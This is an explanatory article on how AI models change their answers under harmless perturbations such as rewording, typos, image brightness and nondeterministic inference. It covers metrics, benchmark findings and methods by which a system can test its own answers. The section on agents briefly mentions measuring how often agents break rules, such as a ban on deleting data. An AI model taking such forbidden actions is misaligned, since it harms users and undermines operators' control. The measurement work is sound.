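# AI systems that detect and report their own sensitivity to noise

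## What is sensitivity to noise, and how does it differ from uncertainty and error?

An AI system is sensitive to noise when a change that should not matter, such as a rewording or a slightly darker image, changes its output. For example, MedGemma 4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images, answered yes when asked "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" but no when asked "Is there radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung?" about the same X-ray. A pneumothorax is a lung that has collapsed because air leaked into the chest, so one of the answers is wrong, and a doctor who asks only once has no way to notice. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) collected 158 such reversals from this model in *PSF-Med*. The model tended to answer yes to casual phrasing ("Can you see...") and no to formal phrasing ("Is there evidence of...").

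A system can check itself for this kind of instability, for instance by answering a reworded version of the question before it replies. It can then flag its answer as likely to be unstable.

### Where the noise comes from

A perturbation is a change to the input, the internal computation or the running conditions that should leave the correct answer the same. Some perturbations arise before the input reaches the model. A camera or scanner adds random variation to every pixel, and compression, resizing and brightness correction add more. In text, people mistype, pick synonyms, reorder clauses and write in different tones.

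Other noise arises after the input is fixed. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable but often does not in practice.

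This happens because computers round numbers to a limited count of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He traces the effect to server load. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so other people's traffic alters the last digits of a user's result. When two tokens are nearly tied, those digits determine which one is chosen, and all the text after it can differ. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace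 as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that fixes the order of addition, all 1,000 were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the type and number of chips also affect the output, and that 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits, nearly removes the variation.

Noise can also enter the network itself when engineers store its weights with fewer digits to save memory, switch off random units (dropout), or add small random numbers to the activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer.

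The definition's condition that a change "should leave the correct answer the same" is hard to apply, because questions that look like paraphrases can have different correct answers. If a patient has a collapsed lung, the correct answer to "Is there a collapsed lung?" is yes and the correct answer to "Can a collapsed lung be ruled out?" is no, so a model that gives both answers is being consistent. Researchers therefore have to filter their paraphrases. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a language-model judge, followed by a test of whether each question implies the other. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filter on 92 to 98 percent of them, depending on the dataset. Because such filters are imperfect, some of what looks like instability in any such study will be a real change of meaning.

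### Two ways to define sensitivity

Sensitivity is how much a system's output, or its confidence in that output, moves under perturbation. The simplest measure counts flips, that is, changes of the final answer. (The Feynman texts differ, but Queens is in New York City, so a sensible count would record no flip there.) For a model $M$, a question $q$ and a set $P(q)$ of paraphrases, Sadanandan and Behzadan use a definition equivalent to

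$$F(q) = \max_{p \in P(q)} \mathbf{1}[M(p) \neq M(q)]$$

The term after "max" is 1 if the answer to paraphrase $p$ differs from the answer to the original question, and 0 otherwise, so $F(q)$ is 1 if even one paraphrase changes the answer. The flip rate is the average of $F(q)$ over all questions.

A flip rate defined like this grows with the number of paraphrases tried. For MedGemma 4B on one set of X-rays, it was 12.4 percent for questions with three paraphrases and 18.2 percent for questions with five, while the share of single paraphrases that changed the answer stayed near 4.8 percent. If each paraphrase changed the answer independently, five would produce a flip rate of about 22 percent. The observed rate is lower, which suggests that flips cluster on certain questions, and this clustering makes it worth trying to flag individual answers.

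Faghih and colleagues measure flips in two other ways. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the majority result across all wordings. A separate measure gives the share of questions on which any wordings produce different results. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a mismatch rate of 13.9 percent and showed some disagreement on 29.7 percent of questions. Its accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points between the original wording and the majority vote, because correct answers gained on some questions offset those lost on others. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without its definition, and stable accuracy does not show that a model's individual answers are stable.

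Counting flips also throws information away. A model that goes from 90 percent "yes" to 60 percent "yes" has moved a long way without flipping, and one that goes from 52 to 48 percent has flipped while hardly moving. The other definition uses the probabilities themselves. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, define it as

$$S_\theta(x;\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \Pi_\varepsilon(\cdot \mid x)}\left[D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)\right]$$

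Here $x$ is the original input and $x'$ is a perturbed copy. $\Pi_\varepsilon(\cdot \mid x)$ is the rule for drawing copies at random, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance from $x$ it allows. $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, and $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ denotes the probabilities the model assigns to all possible outputs given $x$. $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over copies. In practice, one estimates this average from a handful of copies.

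Several choices of $D$ are common. Total variation is the easiest to compute by hand because it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Going from 90/10 to 60/40 gives (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3, and going from 52/48 to 48/52 gives 0.04. Kullback-Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. Jensen-Shannon divergence removes that asymmetry by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them.

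The average describes typical behavior under ordinary noise. Someone worried about an attacker would instead use the maximum over all allowed copies, which is never smaller than the average and is much harder to find.

### Uncertainty

Uncertainty, as the word is used here, is what the system's probabilities express about a single input. Two quantities summarize it. The log-probability of an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it: −0.11 for a probability of 0.9, −0.69 for 0.5, −4.6 for 0.01. For an answer of several tokens one usually averages the log-probabilities, so that long answers do not look doubtful merely because they are long. Entropy describes the whole spread of possible answers instead of one of them:

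$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

The entropy, in nats, is 0 when one answer $y$ has all the probability, 0.33 for a 90/10 split between two answers and 0.69 for an even split.

Uncertainty concerns a model's answer to one input, while sensitivity concerns how much the answer changes between similar inputs. A model that gives heads a 50 percent chance under every phrasing of a question about a fair coin is as uncertain as it can be, but it is not at all sensitive to phrasing. A model that gives "yes" a 98 percent chance under one phrasing and "no" a 98 percent chance under another has very little uncertainty under either phrasing but is extremely sensitive to the change. Asking the identical question many times shows only how much the answers vary under one phrasing, so it can miss the second model's fault entirely. Faghih and colleagues therefore switched off random sampling to isolate the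 effect of wording.

Hiremath and Hiremath argue that sensitivity $S$ and entropy $H$ should rise together, and propose the score $S - \lambda H$, where $\lambda$ sets how much entropy should offset a given amount of sensitivity. A positive score means that the output changes more than its expressed uncertainty accounts for. A negative score is harder to interpret, since the well-behaved coin model has one.

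Researchers also divide uncertainty by its origin. Uncertainty from the data (the technical term is aleatoric) is chance in the thing itself. The fair coin is the example in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026): no further training would improve on 50 percent. Uncertainty from the model's ignorance (epistemic) shrinks with more knowledge. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the case of a model trained mainly on English that faces a language with few written sources, where more multilingual training data would help. A standard formula, which *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) sets out, splits the total entropy accordingly:

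$$H(y \mid x) = H(y \mid x,\theta) + I(y;\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the entropy that would remain if one knew the right parameters $\theta$. The second, the mutual information, is the part that comes from not knowing them.

Suppose two versions of a model are equally plausible given the training data. If both give heads a probability of 50 percent, the combined prediction is 50 percent and its entropy is 0.69, all of it in the first term. If one gives heads a probability of 100 percent and the other gives it 0 percent, the combined prediction and its entropy are the same, but all of the entropy is in the second term, which measures ignorance.

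*Position* (2025), a critique of the whole division, disputes that last reading. It points out that a rival definition measures ignorance by how many candidate models remain. Only two remain here, so ignorance is close to zero by that definition, even though the formula puts it at its highest.

Sensitivity to noise differs from ignorance, even though a harmless rewording changes nothing in the world and any resulting change in the answer must come from the model. Sensitivity is measured by varying the input while the model's parameters stay fixed. The mutual-information formula for ignorance instead varies the parameters for a single input, so the two measures can disagree. Sensitivity is more practical to measure, because anyone can reword a question, while mutual information has no workable estimator for models as large as today's language models.

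### Error, and the four combinations

One can measure sensitivity and uncertainty without knowing the right answer, but error depends on what that answer is. Both stable and unstable answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

When a model succeeds in the ordinary way, its answers are both stable and correct. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked Meta's LLaMA 2 which European country has fado as its national music, and every sampled reply was Portugal.

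An answer can also be correct but unstable, meaning that another run might give a wrong one. When asked repeatedly for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named the mutant protein KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly named KRAS G12D.

When a model's answer is unstable and wrong, the model often makes up a new one each time. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 what the protein stard10, which carries lipids, does. It gave a different function in each sample, including regulating the cell's skeleton and suppressing genetic recombination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an open model was asked for the birthday of a researcher born in the autumn and answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

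The remaining, troublesome combination is the stable error, a wrong answer that stays the same under every perturbation tried. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 2 picked the same wrong option under all five prompt styles on 77 of 200 medical exam questions. Farquhar and colleagues attribute stable errors to causes such as misconceptions in the training data or systematic failures of reasoning, which differ from the causes of arbitrary errors. Their method does not try to catch stable errors.

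The number of errors that count as stable depends on how strict the test is. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, require 15 random samples to agree in meaning with the model's most probable answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) requires only 80 percent agreement, and counts 1,213 of its 2,014 errors as stable.

A model's answers can be stable because it is not using the evidence. On X-ray questions, MedGemma 27B changed its answers less often than the 4B version, but it also gave the same answer 85 percent of the time after Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a blank image.

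If a question has one right answer and its paraphrases are equivalent, a model that changes its answer between them must be wrong at least once, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

### Scoring confidence and flags

Calibration and the Brier score both compare a system's stated confidence with actual outcomes. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right. In a perfectly calibrated system, 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence are correct. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. An answer given with a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

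AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a flag for wrong answers scores two wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers at 0.5 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

These measures can disagree. A system that is right 60 percent of the time and states 60 percent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24. But its AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC also depends on which cases count as positive. A flag may be very good at ranking answers by whether they will flip but rather poor at ranking them by whether they are wrong, because some wrong answers are stable.

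### From a measurement to a decision

A system can act on a sensitivity score only after someone sets a threshold. Suppose the operator allows at most one reversal, and the system reverses its answer to the collapsed-lung question under two of five rewordings. If the count were within the limit, the system would simply answer. Because the count is above the limit, the system can disclose, giving its "yes" with a warning that the answer changed under rewording; abstain, giving no answer; or defer, passing the X-ray to a radiologist. A stricter limit lowers coverage, the share of cases that the system answers itself. The operator hopes it will also lower selective risk, the error rate among those cases, but whether it does depends on how many of the errors were unstable to begin with.

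## How often do today's systems change their answers when nothing important has changed?

Leading commercial models change their answers on about 3 to 30 percent of questions, depending on the noise, the task and how researchers count changes. In most of these experiments, the researchers did not resubmit the unchanged input as a control, so some of the changes may be unrelated to the noise. The commercial models discussed below also now have successors.

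### Rewording

In a July 2026 study, Faghih and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested 13 models on four benchmarks: SimpleQA (obscure facts), TruthfulQA (questions likely to elicit popular misconceptions), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the questions, following one instruction at a time, such as to reorder the clauses or to sound more formal. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that shared 80 percent or more of its words with the original and put the rest through the two meaning checks described in the previous section.

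The newest commercial model in the study is GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Its results, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Mismatch rate | Questions with any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 9.1 | 21.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 |

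Paraphrases that change the meaning distort low mismatch rates the most. On GSM8K, human annotators disagreed with the filter on 7.6 percent of pairs, more than twice GPT-4.1's mismatch rate of 3.1 percent. When the researchers also required GPT-5 to confirm that the meaning was the same, GPT-4.1's rate fell to 2.0 percent and GPT-4.1-mini's halved, while the weaker Llama-3.1 8B's fell only from 10.6 to 9.5 percent. A sizeable part of the stronger models' apparent instability on these problems therefore probably came from changes in meaning.

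Across all 13 models, average accuracy typically moved by less than 5 points, but the mismatch rate reached 23 percent. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, came close to that maximum on TruthfulQA, and its published rates show how so many answers can change without changing accuracy. Graders labeled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and 89 of 385 questions (23.1 percent) had a different label under the majority vote than under the original wording. The model lost a correct answer on 22 of them and gained one on another 22, so accuracy stayed at exactly 16.9 percent. The other 45, about half of the changes, were between incorrect and not attempted, which does not affect accuracy.

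The other figure, that up to 47 percent of paraphrase sets contain conflicting answers, also comes from a small Qwen-3 model. It is higher because one paraphrase with a different answer makes the whole set count as conflicting, and GSM8K questions had more than eight paraphrases each on average.

Faghih and colleagues also measure what they call the reliability gap, the difference between the share of questions a model answers correctly under at least one wording and the share it answers correctly under every wording. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, these shares were 85.7 and 58.5 percent, a gap of 27 points, and ordinary accuracy was 76.3 percent. On SimpleQA, the shares were 49.2 and 25.0 percent. The researchers interpret the higher share as knowledge that the model has but does not reliably retrieve, arguing that a lucky guess is very unlikely in an open-ended answer. That argument is convincing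 for obscure names and dates, but less so for questions with only a few plausible answers. Adding paraphrases can also widen the gap but never narrow it.

Larger models were generally more stable, and models that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering were also more stable on average. With reasoning switched on, the share of TruthfulQA questions that Qwen-3 32B got right under every wording rose from 44.1 to 69.8 percent, though on a smaller set of questions. But its mismatch rate on SimpleQA also rose, from 15.0 to 20.5 percent. Reasoning may help less when a model has to recall the answer and cannot work it out.

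### Slightly altered images

Small changes to a picture also cause flips. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, brightened or darkened the pictures in physics questions by about half a photographic stop, which is roughly 40 percent more light or 30 percent less. In this test, part of their VISFLIP framework, the flip rate was 9.6 percent for GPT-5.5 and 21.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The two models are almost equally accurate on the original pictures, at 93.2 and 91.8 percent, so accuracy is a poor guide to which of them is more stable. Two small open models had much higher flip rates, 47.6 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4 percent for Gemma-3-12B.

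These rates depend on testing 15 randomly altered copies of each picture. GPT-5.5's 9.6 percent corresponds to 41 flips, which implies about 427 pictures, so the rate evidently counts pictures on which at least one of the 15 copies changed the answer. A single altered copy is less likely to change the answer. If all pictures were equally fragile, changes on only 0.7 percent of copies would produce GPT-5.5's figure, and 1.6 percent would produce Claude's. If the flips cluster on a few pictures, the rates per copy are higher.

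With so many tries, even rare run-to-run variation adds up. If GPT-5.5 changed its answer to an untouched picture once in every 150 calls, fifteen calls per picture would give a flip rate of about 9.5 percent with no change of exposure. Jung and colleagues reran one complete experiment on an open model, and all 1,040 outputs were identical. They report no such check for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so we don't know how much of those two figures the exposure caused.

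Of GPT-5.5's 41 flips, 31 were on pictures that also flipped Qwen3-VL-8B. This suggests that certain questions are fragile for many models. But a fragile question might flip just as easily on a rerun with the same input, so the overlap doesn't establish what caused the flips.

In the open models, researchers could also locate where the answers began to differ. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote identical text about two versions of a robot scene until one run continued with "a new task" and the other with "another task". The runs then ended in different predictions about the robot's next action. Across the Qwen and Gemma runs that ended in a flip, the original and altered pictures led to different next tokens at 2,775 points. The probabilities of the top two tokens were less than 0.3 apart at 93.0 percent of these points, compared with 11.7 percent of the 88,071 points where the next token was the same.

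Answers therefore diverge mostly at close calls. But close calls are common, and those percentages imply that about four in five of them had the same outcome for both pictures. Close calls on the original picture also did little to predict a later flip, since the chance of one stayed between 48 and 60 percent however close the calls were.

Jung and colleagues tried other kinds of damage on the open models. Changing the contrast and brightness of medical images changed Qwen3-VL-8B's answers in 58.3 percent of 192 cases, and rotating the images by a few degrees changed them in 57.3 percent. Smudges on a robot's camera lens changed its answers in only 15.4 percent of robot scenes. The medical questions were demanding because the researchers had removed those that a model could answer without seeing the image.

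### Typos

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misspelled one word in ten by replacing a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. They tested GPT-5.4 with and without extended reasoning. Besides GSM8K, they used BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), PIQA (practical common sense) and HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions per task.

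| Task | Off: no typos | Off: wrong key | Off: swapped letters | On: no typos | On: wrong key | On: swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88 | 77 | 87 | 89 | 70 | 86 |
| PIQA | 95 | 79 | 88 | 91 | 83 | 90 |
| HellaSwag | 83 | 77 | 86 | 86 | 63 | 78 |
| GSM8K | 97 | 93 | 82 | 96 | 87 | 73 |
| Average | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

Wrong keys lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, but the samples are too small to be sure, and on PIQA reasoning seemed to help. With 100 questions, an accuracy near 80 percent has a standard error of 4 points. Even after pooling all four tasks, the 5.4-point difference between the two drops has a standard error of about 3.5 points, assuming the scores are independent.

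These figures are changes in accuracy, so they give only a lower limit on the number of flips. For example, GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 3 points higher on HellaSwag after the letters were swapped, so it must have gained some correct answers, but it may also have lost others.

Some of the typos also change the correct answer, so they are not perturbations in the sense used here. For example, swapping the digits of 14 gives 41, which creates a different problem. Among four open models on GSM8K, swaps made 77 percent of previously correct answers wrong when they affected a number and 33 percent when they did not.

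This may explain why *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) was more favorable. Golsefid expanded 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 variants, required every reworded or misspelled variant to keep the original numbers, and found that the stronger models coped well with rewording, misspelling and changes of layout. The four models were older ones, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test was also lenient, since it counted a model as having "collapsed" only when its accuracy fell below 80 percent of its usual level. Many answers can change without accuracy falling that far, because those that change from wrong to right offset those that change from right to wrong.

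The kind of noise matters more than the amount. Inserting fillers such as "um" and "you know" lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K only from 84.5 to 84.0 percent, while swapping letters lowered it to 56.9 percent. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how text is split into tokens. A misspelled word breaks into unfamiliar fragments, whereas a filler adds familiar tokens and leaves the other words intact.

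### The same input again

Users also see variation when they change nothing. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight models the same 100 customer-support records and asked each of three questions ten times, for example what the top five reasons for giving feedback were. They used each provider's default settings. The answers were lists of themes, so the researchers compared them two at a time with a measure called theme churn:

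$$d = 1 - \frac{2M}{K_1 + K_2}$$

$K_1$ and $K_2$ are the numbers of themes in the two lists, and $M$ is the number of themes that match. Two lists of five with two themes in common have a churn of 0.6. Average churn was 0.62 for Claude Fable 5, 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so even with the most stable model, two reports on identical records shared only about two themes in five.

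These numbers depend heavily on the matching rule. A program counted two themes as the same when their names had a similarity of at least 0.82, on a scale where 1 means identical. In a fresh set of runs with Fable 5, churn was 0.55 at this threshold, 0.36 at a threshold of 0.76, and 0.81 at a threshold of 0.90. Some of the churn must therefore come from the same theme appearing under different names. Two different lists may also both be fair summaries, since the question has no single correct answer.

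Much of the variation went away when the categories were fixed in advance. On 1,000 records, Claude Opus 4.8 had a churn of 0.77 when it grouped the records from scratch each time, and 0.10 as part of an agent that looked up stored categories. Bagal and colleagues acknowledge that this may only move the instability, because rebuilding the stored categories could produce different ones.

Default settings include random sampling, which probably explains much of this variation. Switching it off doesn't guarantee repeatable answers, because batching, chip type and number format still affect rounding, as the previous section described. Bagal and colleagues cite further work from 2025 that found variation on hosted services whose settings should have made them deterministic.

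To make their rerun match exactly, Jung and colleagues processed one request at a time, fixed the order of calculation and switched off a number format that keeps fewer digits. Their method for repairing flips uses a stored set of directions in the model's activations. When they recomputed these directions, the values agreed to about one part in a million, but the method's score could still shift by several points because the tiny differences determined which token the model chose when two were nearly tied.

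### Subtracting run-to-run variation

Rounding errors and altered pictures can both change a system's answer when its top two options are nearly tied, so we can't tell from a single change which one caused it. To separate the two, we have to measure how often the answer changes when the input stays the same.

Suppose a model answers yes to a question in 70 percent of runs, and does the same for a paraphrase of it. The rewording has no effect, but single runs of the two versions will still disagree 42 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), which could look like extreme sensitivity to wording. Two runs of the original question also disagree 42 percent of the time, so subtracting this baseline correctly gives a wording effect of zero.

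If the paraphrase gets a yes in only 30 percent of runs, the two versions disagree 58 percent of the time. Subtracting the 42 percent baseline leaves 16 percentage points due to the wording. For any yes/no question, if the two versions get a yes with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and the baseline is the average of their own run-to-run disagreement rates, the remainder is $(p-q)^2$.

The control also needs as many tries as the test. If a model changes its answer on 1 percent of resubmissions, independently each time, then 15 resubmissions will produce at least one change on 14 percent of pictures. If at least one of 15 altered copies changes the answer on 20 percent of pictures, the alteration accounts for only about 6 points. Someone who resubmitted each picture only once would subtract 1 point instead of 14 and wrongly attribute 19 points to the alteration.

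Without such controls, the figures for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 combine the effects of wording or exposure with run-to-run variation. They are still useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, because both affect that person. They are less useful to an engineer, because the two need different fixes. Fixing the order of addition would stop rounding errors from changing the answer but would not reduce sensitivity to wording.

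### Agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools, so it has many more points at which two runs can diverge. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to divide reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs end in the same result, take similar steps and cost about the same.
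- Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, when data arrives in another format or when someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, such as a ban on deleting data, and how much harm results.

Researchers used twelve metrics to measure the reliability of 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only a little. The leading companies' models had similar scores. Consistency and predictability needed the most work. The overall reliability score leaves out safety, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent.

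The definition of consistency may partly explain the slow progress. Each task gets a score of $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs in which the agent completes it, and outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks.

A task contributes 1 to the consistency score if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds in nine runs out of ten, and 0 if it succeeds in half of them. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now completes it half the time has become more capable, but its consistency on that task has dropped from 1 to 0. The drop describes its behavior fairly, but it means we should expect some loss of consistency while agents are still learning to do a task.

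The robustness scores, by contrast, probably understate how often answers change. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy under perturbation by normal accuracy and cap the result at 1, so gains on some tasks cancel out losses on others. By that measure, GPT-4.1's answers to reworded SimpleQA questions would score 0.98, even though rewording produced some disagreement on 29.7 percent of the questions.

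## How can a system measure its sensitivity by altering its own input?

Researchers measure flip rates across whole benchmarks, but a deployed system can run the same kind of test on a single question before it replies. The test doesn't require the right answer, because the system only compares its own answers with one another.

The idea comes from image classifiers. A program makes several slightly shifted, cropped or brightened copies of a picture, runs the classifier on each and compares the predictions. Another version keeps the picture unchanged and switches off random units inside the network on each run. Customers can't switch off units in a commercial language model because they have no access to the network, as Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *SPUQ*, but they can still change the question.

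### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Make several altered copies of the question, for example by asking a language model to paraphrase it.
2. Run the model on the original and on every copy.
3. Group the answers by meaning, so that "USA" and "The United States" count as one answer.
4. Turn the disagreement between the groups into a score.

In an example from Gao and colleagues, GPT-3 was asked "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" and answered no with a probability of 92 percent. Jay-Z is 17 years older, so the correct answer is yes. The model answered yes to two of four paraphrases (with probabilities of 83 and 94 percent) and no to the other two (97 and 95 percent). Only half of the paraphrases produced the original answer, so the system would give it a confidence of 0.5. If the system had instead rerun the original wording four times, all four answers would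 have been no about 72 percent of the time (0.92⁴).

There are several ways to compute the score in the last step. One is the share of copies that disagree with the original answer, which is 0.5 here. Another is the entropy of all five answers, three no and two yes, which is 0.67 nats. A third measure, Deg, is one minus the average agreement over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself, and comes to 0.48. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 uncertainty measures in *The Origins of Stochasticity* and found that Deg and a closely related measure performed best overall.

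### Rerunning the same input

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, runs the same question several times without altering it and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. A separate, smaller model checks whether one answer entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Answers that entail each other go into the same cluster. The score is the entropy of the clusters, computed from the share of answers in each.

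Five answers that fall into clusters of three, one and one have a semantic entropy of 0.95 nats. The entropy is 0 if all five agree and 1.61 if all five differ.

Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that a model repeats in every sampled answer. But rewording the question can expose some of these mistakes, because the model repeats them consistently only under one wording. GPT-3's answer about Jay-Z was nearly such a case.

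### Separating the effect of wording from chance

Suppose a system writes four paraphrases of a question, runs each four times, and gets eight answers of A and eight of B. The pooled entropy is 0.69 nats, but the cause depends on how the answers are distributed:

| Answers to the four paraphrases | Pooled entropy | Average entropy within a paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAA, AAAA, BBBB, BBBB | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
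| AABB, AABB, AABB, AABB | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| AAAB, AAAB, ABBB, ABBB | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

In the first row, the wording alone decides the answer, so rerunning any one of these paraphrases would show no uncertainty. In the second row, the wording has no effect, and all of the entropy is sampling noise. In the third row, both wording and sampling noise contribute to the entropy.

The formula behind the table is

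$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)$$

Here $p_i$ is the distribution of answers to paraphrase $i$, $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions, and $n$ is the number of paraphrases. The first term on the right is the sampling part. The second is the wording part, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of $p_i$ from $\bar p$. This is the mutual-information formula from the first section, with paraphrases in place of model parameters.

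The system has to cluster all 16 answers together to tell whether answers to different paraphrases are the same. It should also run every paraphrase equally often. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026), which applies the same formula to clarified versions of a question, notes that the second part then can't be negative.

Researchers name the two parts inconsistently. Gao and colleagues link sensitivity to paraphrasing with epistemic uncertainty, the model's ignorance. Researchers who compare different interpretations of an ambiguous question call the same part aleatoric, because the ambiguity lies in the question. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes both conventions. The names "wording part" and "sampling part" avoid this inconsistency.

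With few runs, the wording part comes out too high. If every paraphrase really gives A half the time, four runs will often split three to one or four to none by chance. The formula then gives a wording part of about 0.12 nats on average, although the true value is zero. The 0.13 in the third row of the table is therefore very weak evidence that wording matters.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, allow for this effect in a similar measure. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and split the variance of these numbers into variance between paraphrases and variance between runs of the same paraphrase. With four runs per paraphrase, about 25 percent of the variance would lie between paraphrases even if wording had no effect. On trivia questions, they measured 38.0 percent for the base version of Llama 2 and 40.7 percent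 for the chat version. Wording therefore affected both models, and the chat model slightly more.

### SPUQ

SPUQ, which Gao and colleagues developed at the software company Intuit, was an early attempt to apply the full procedure to language models. It can paraphrase the question, add meaningless tokens such as extra spaces or question marks, or replace the system message, the standing instruction that precedes the user's question ("You are a friendly assistant" instead of "You are a helpful assistant"). It can also change the temperature. One way it scores the original answer $y_0$ is

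$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

where $k$ is the number of copies, $y_i$ is the answer to copy $i$, and $s$ is the similarity of two texts. The weight $w_i$ is the similarity of copy $i$ to the original question, so that a bad paraphrase counts for less. If three copies with a weight of 1 agree with the original answer and one with a weight of 0.5 disagrees, the confidence is 0.86 instead of 0.75. This protects against paraphrases that wander off topic, but much less against one that inserts the word "not", which leaves nearly all the other words in place.

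Gao and colleagues tested SPUQ on five models, including GPT-4. It reduced expected calibration error by half on average. This error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged across groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

Some of that improvement came from a higher temperature. In each of five rounds of tuning for GPT-4, the best temperature was either 1.0 or 2.0, up from 0.7. Cox and colleagues argue that a high temperature spreads out the answers to every question and so lowers the model's confidence in all of them. That improves the calibration of an overconfident model even if it doesn't reveal which answers are fragile. In their experiments, changing the temperature improved the ranking of answers only when it also reduced accuracy, while paraphrasing improved the ranking without reducing accuracy.

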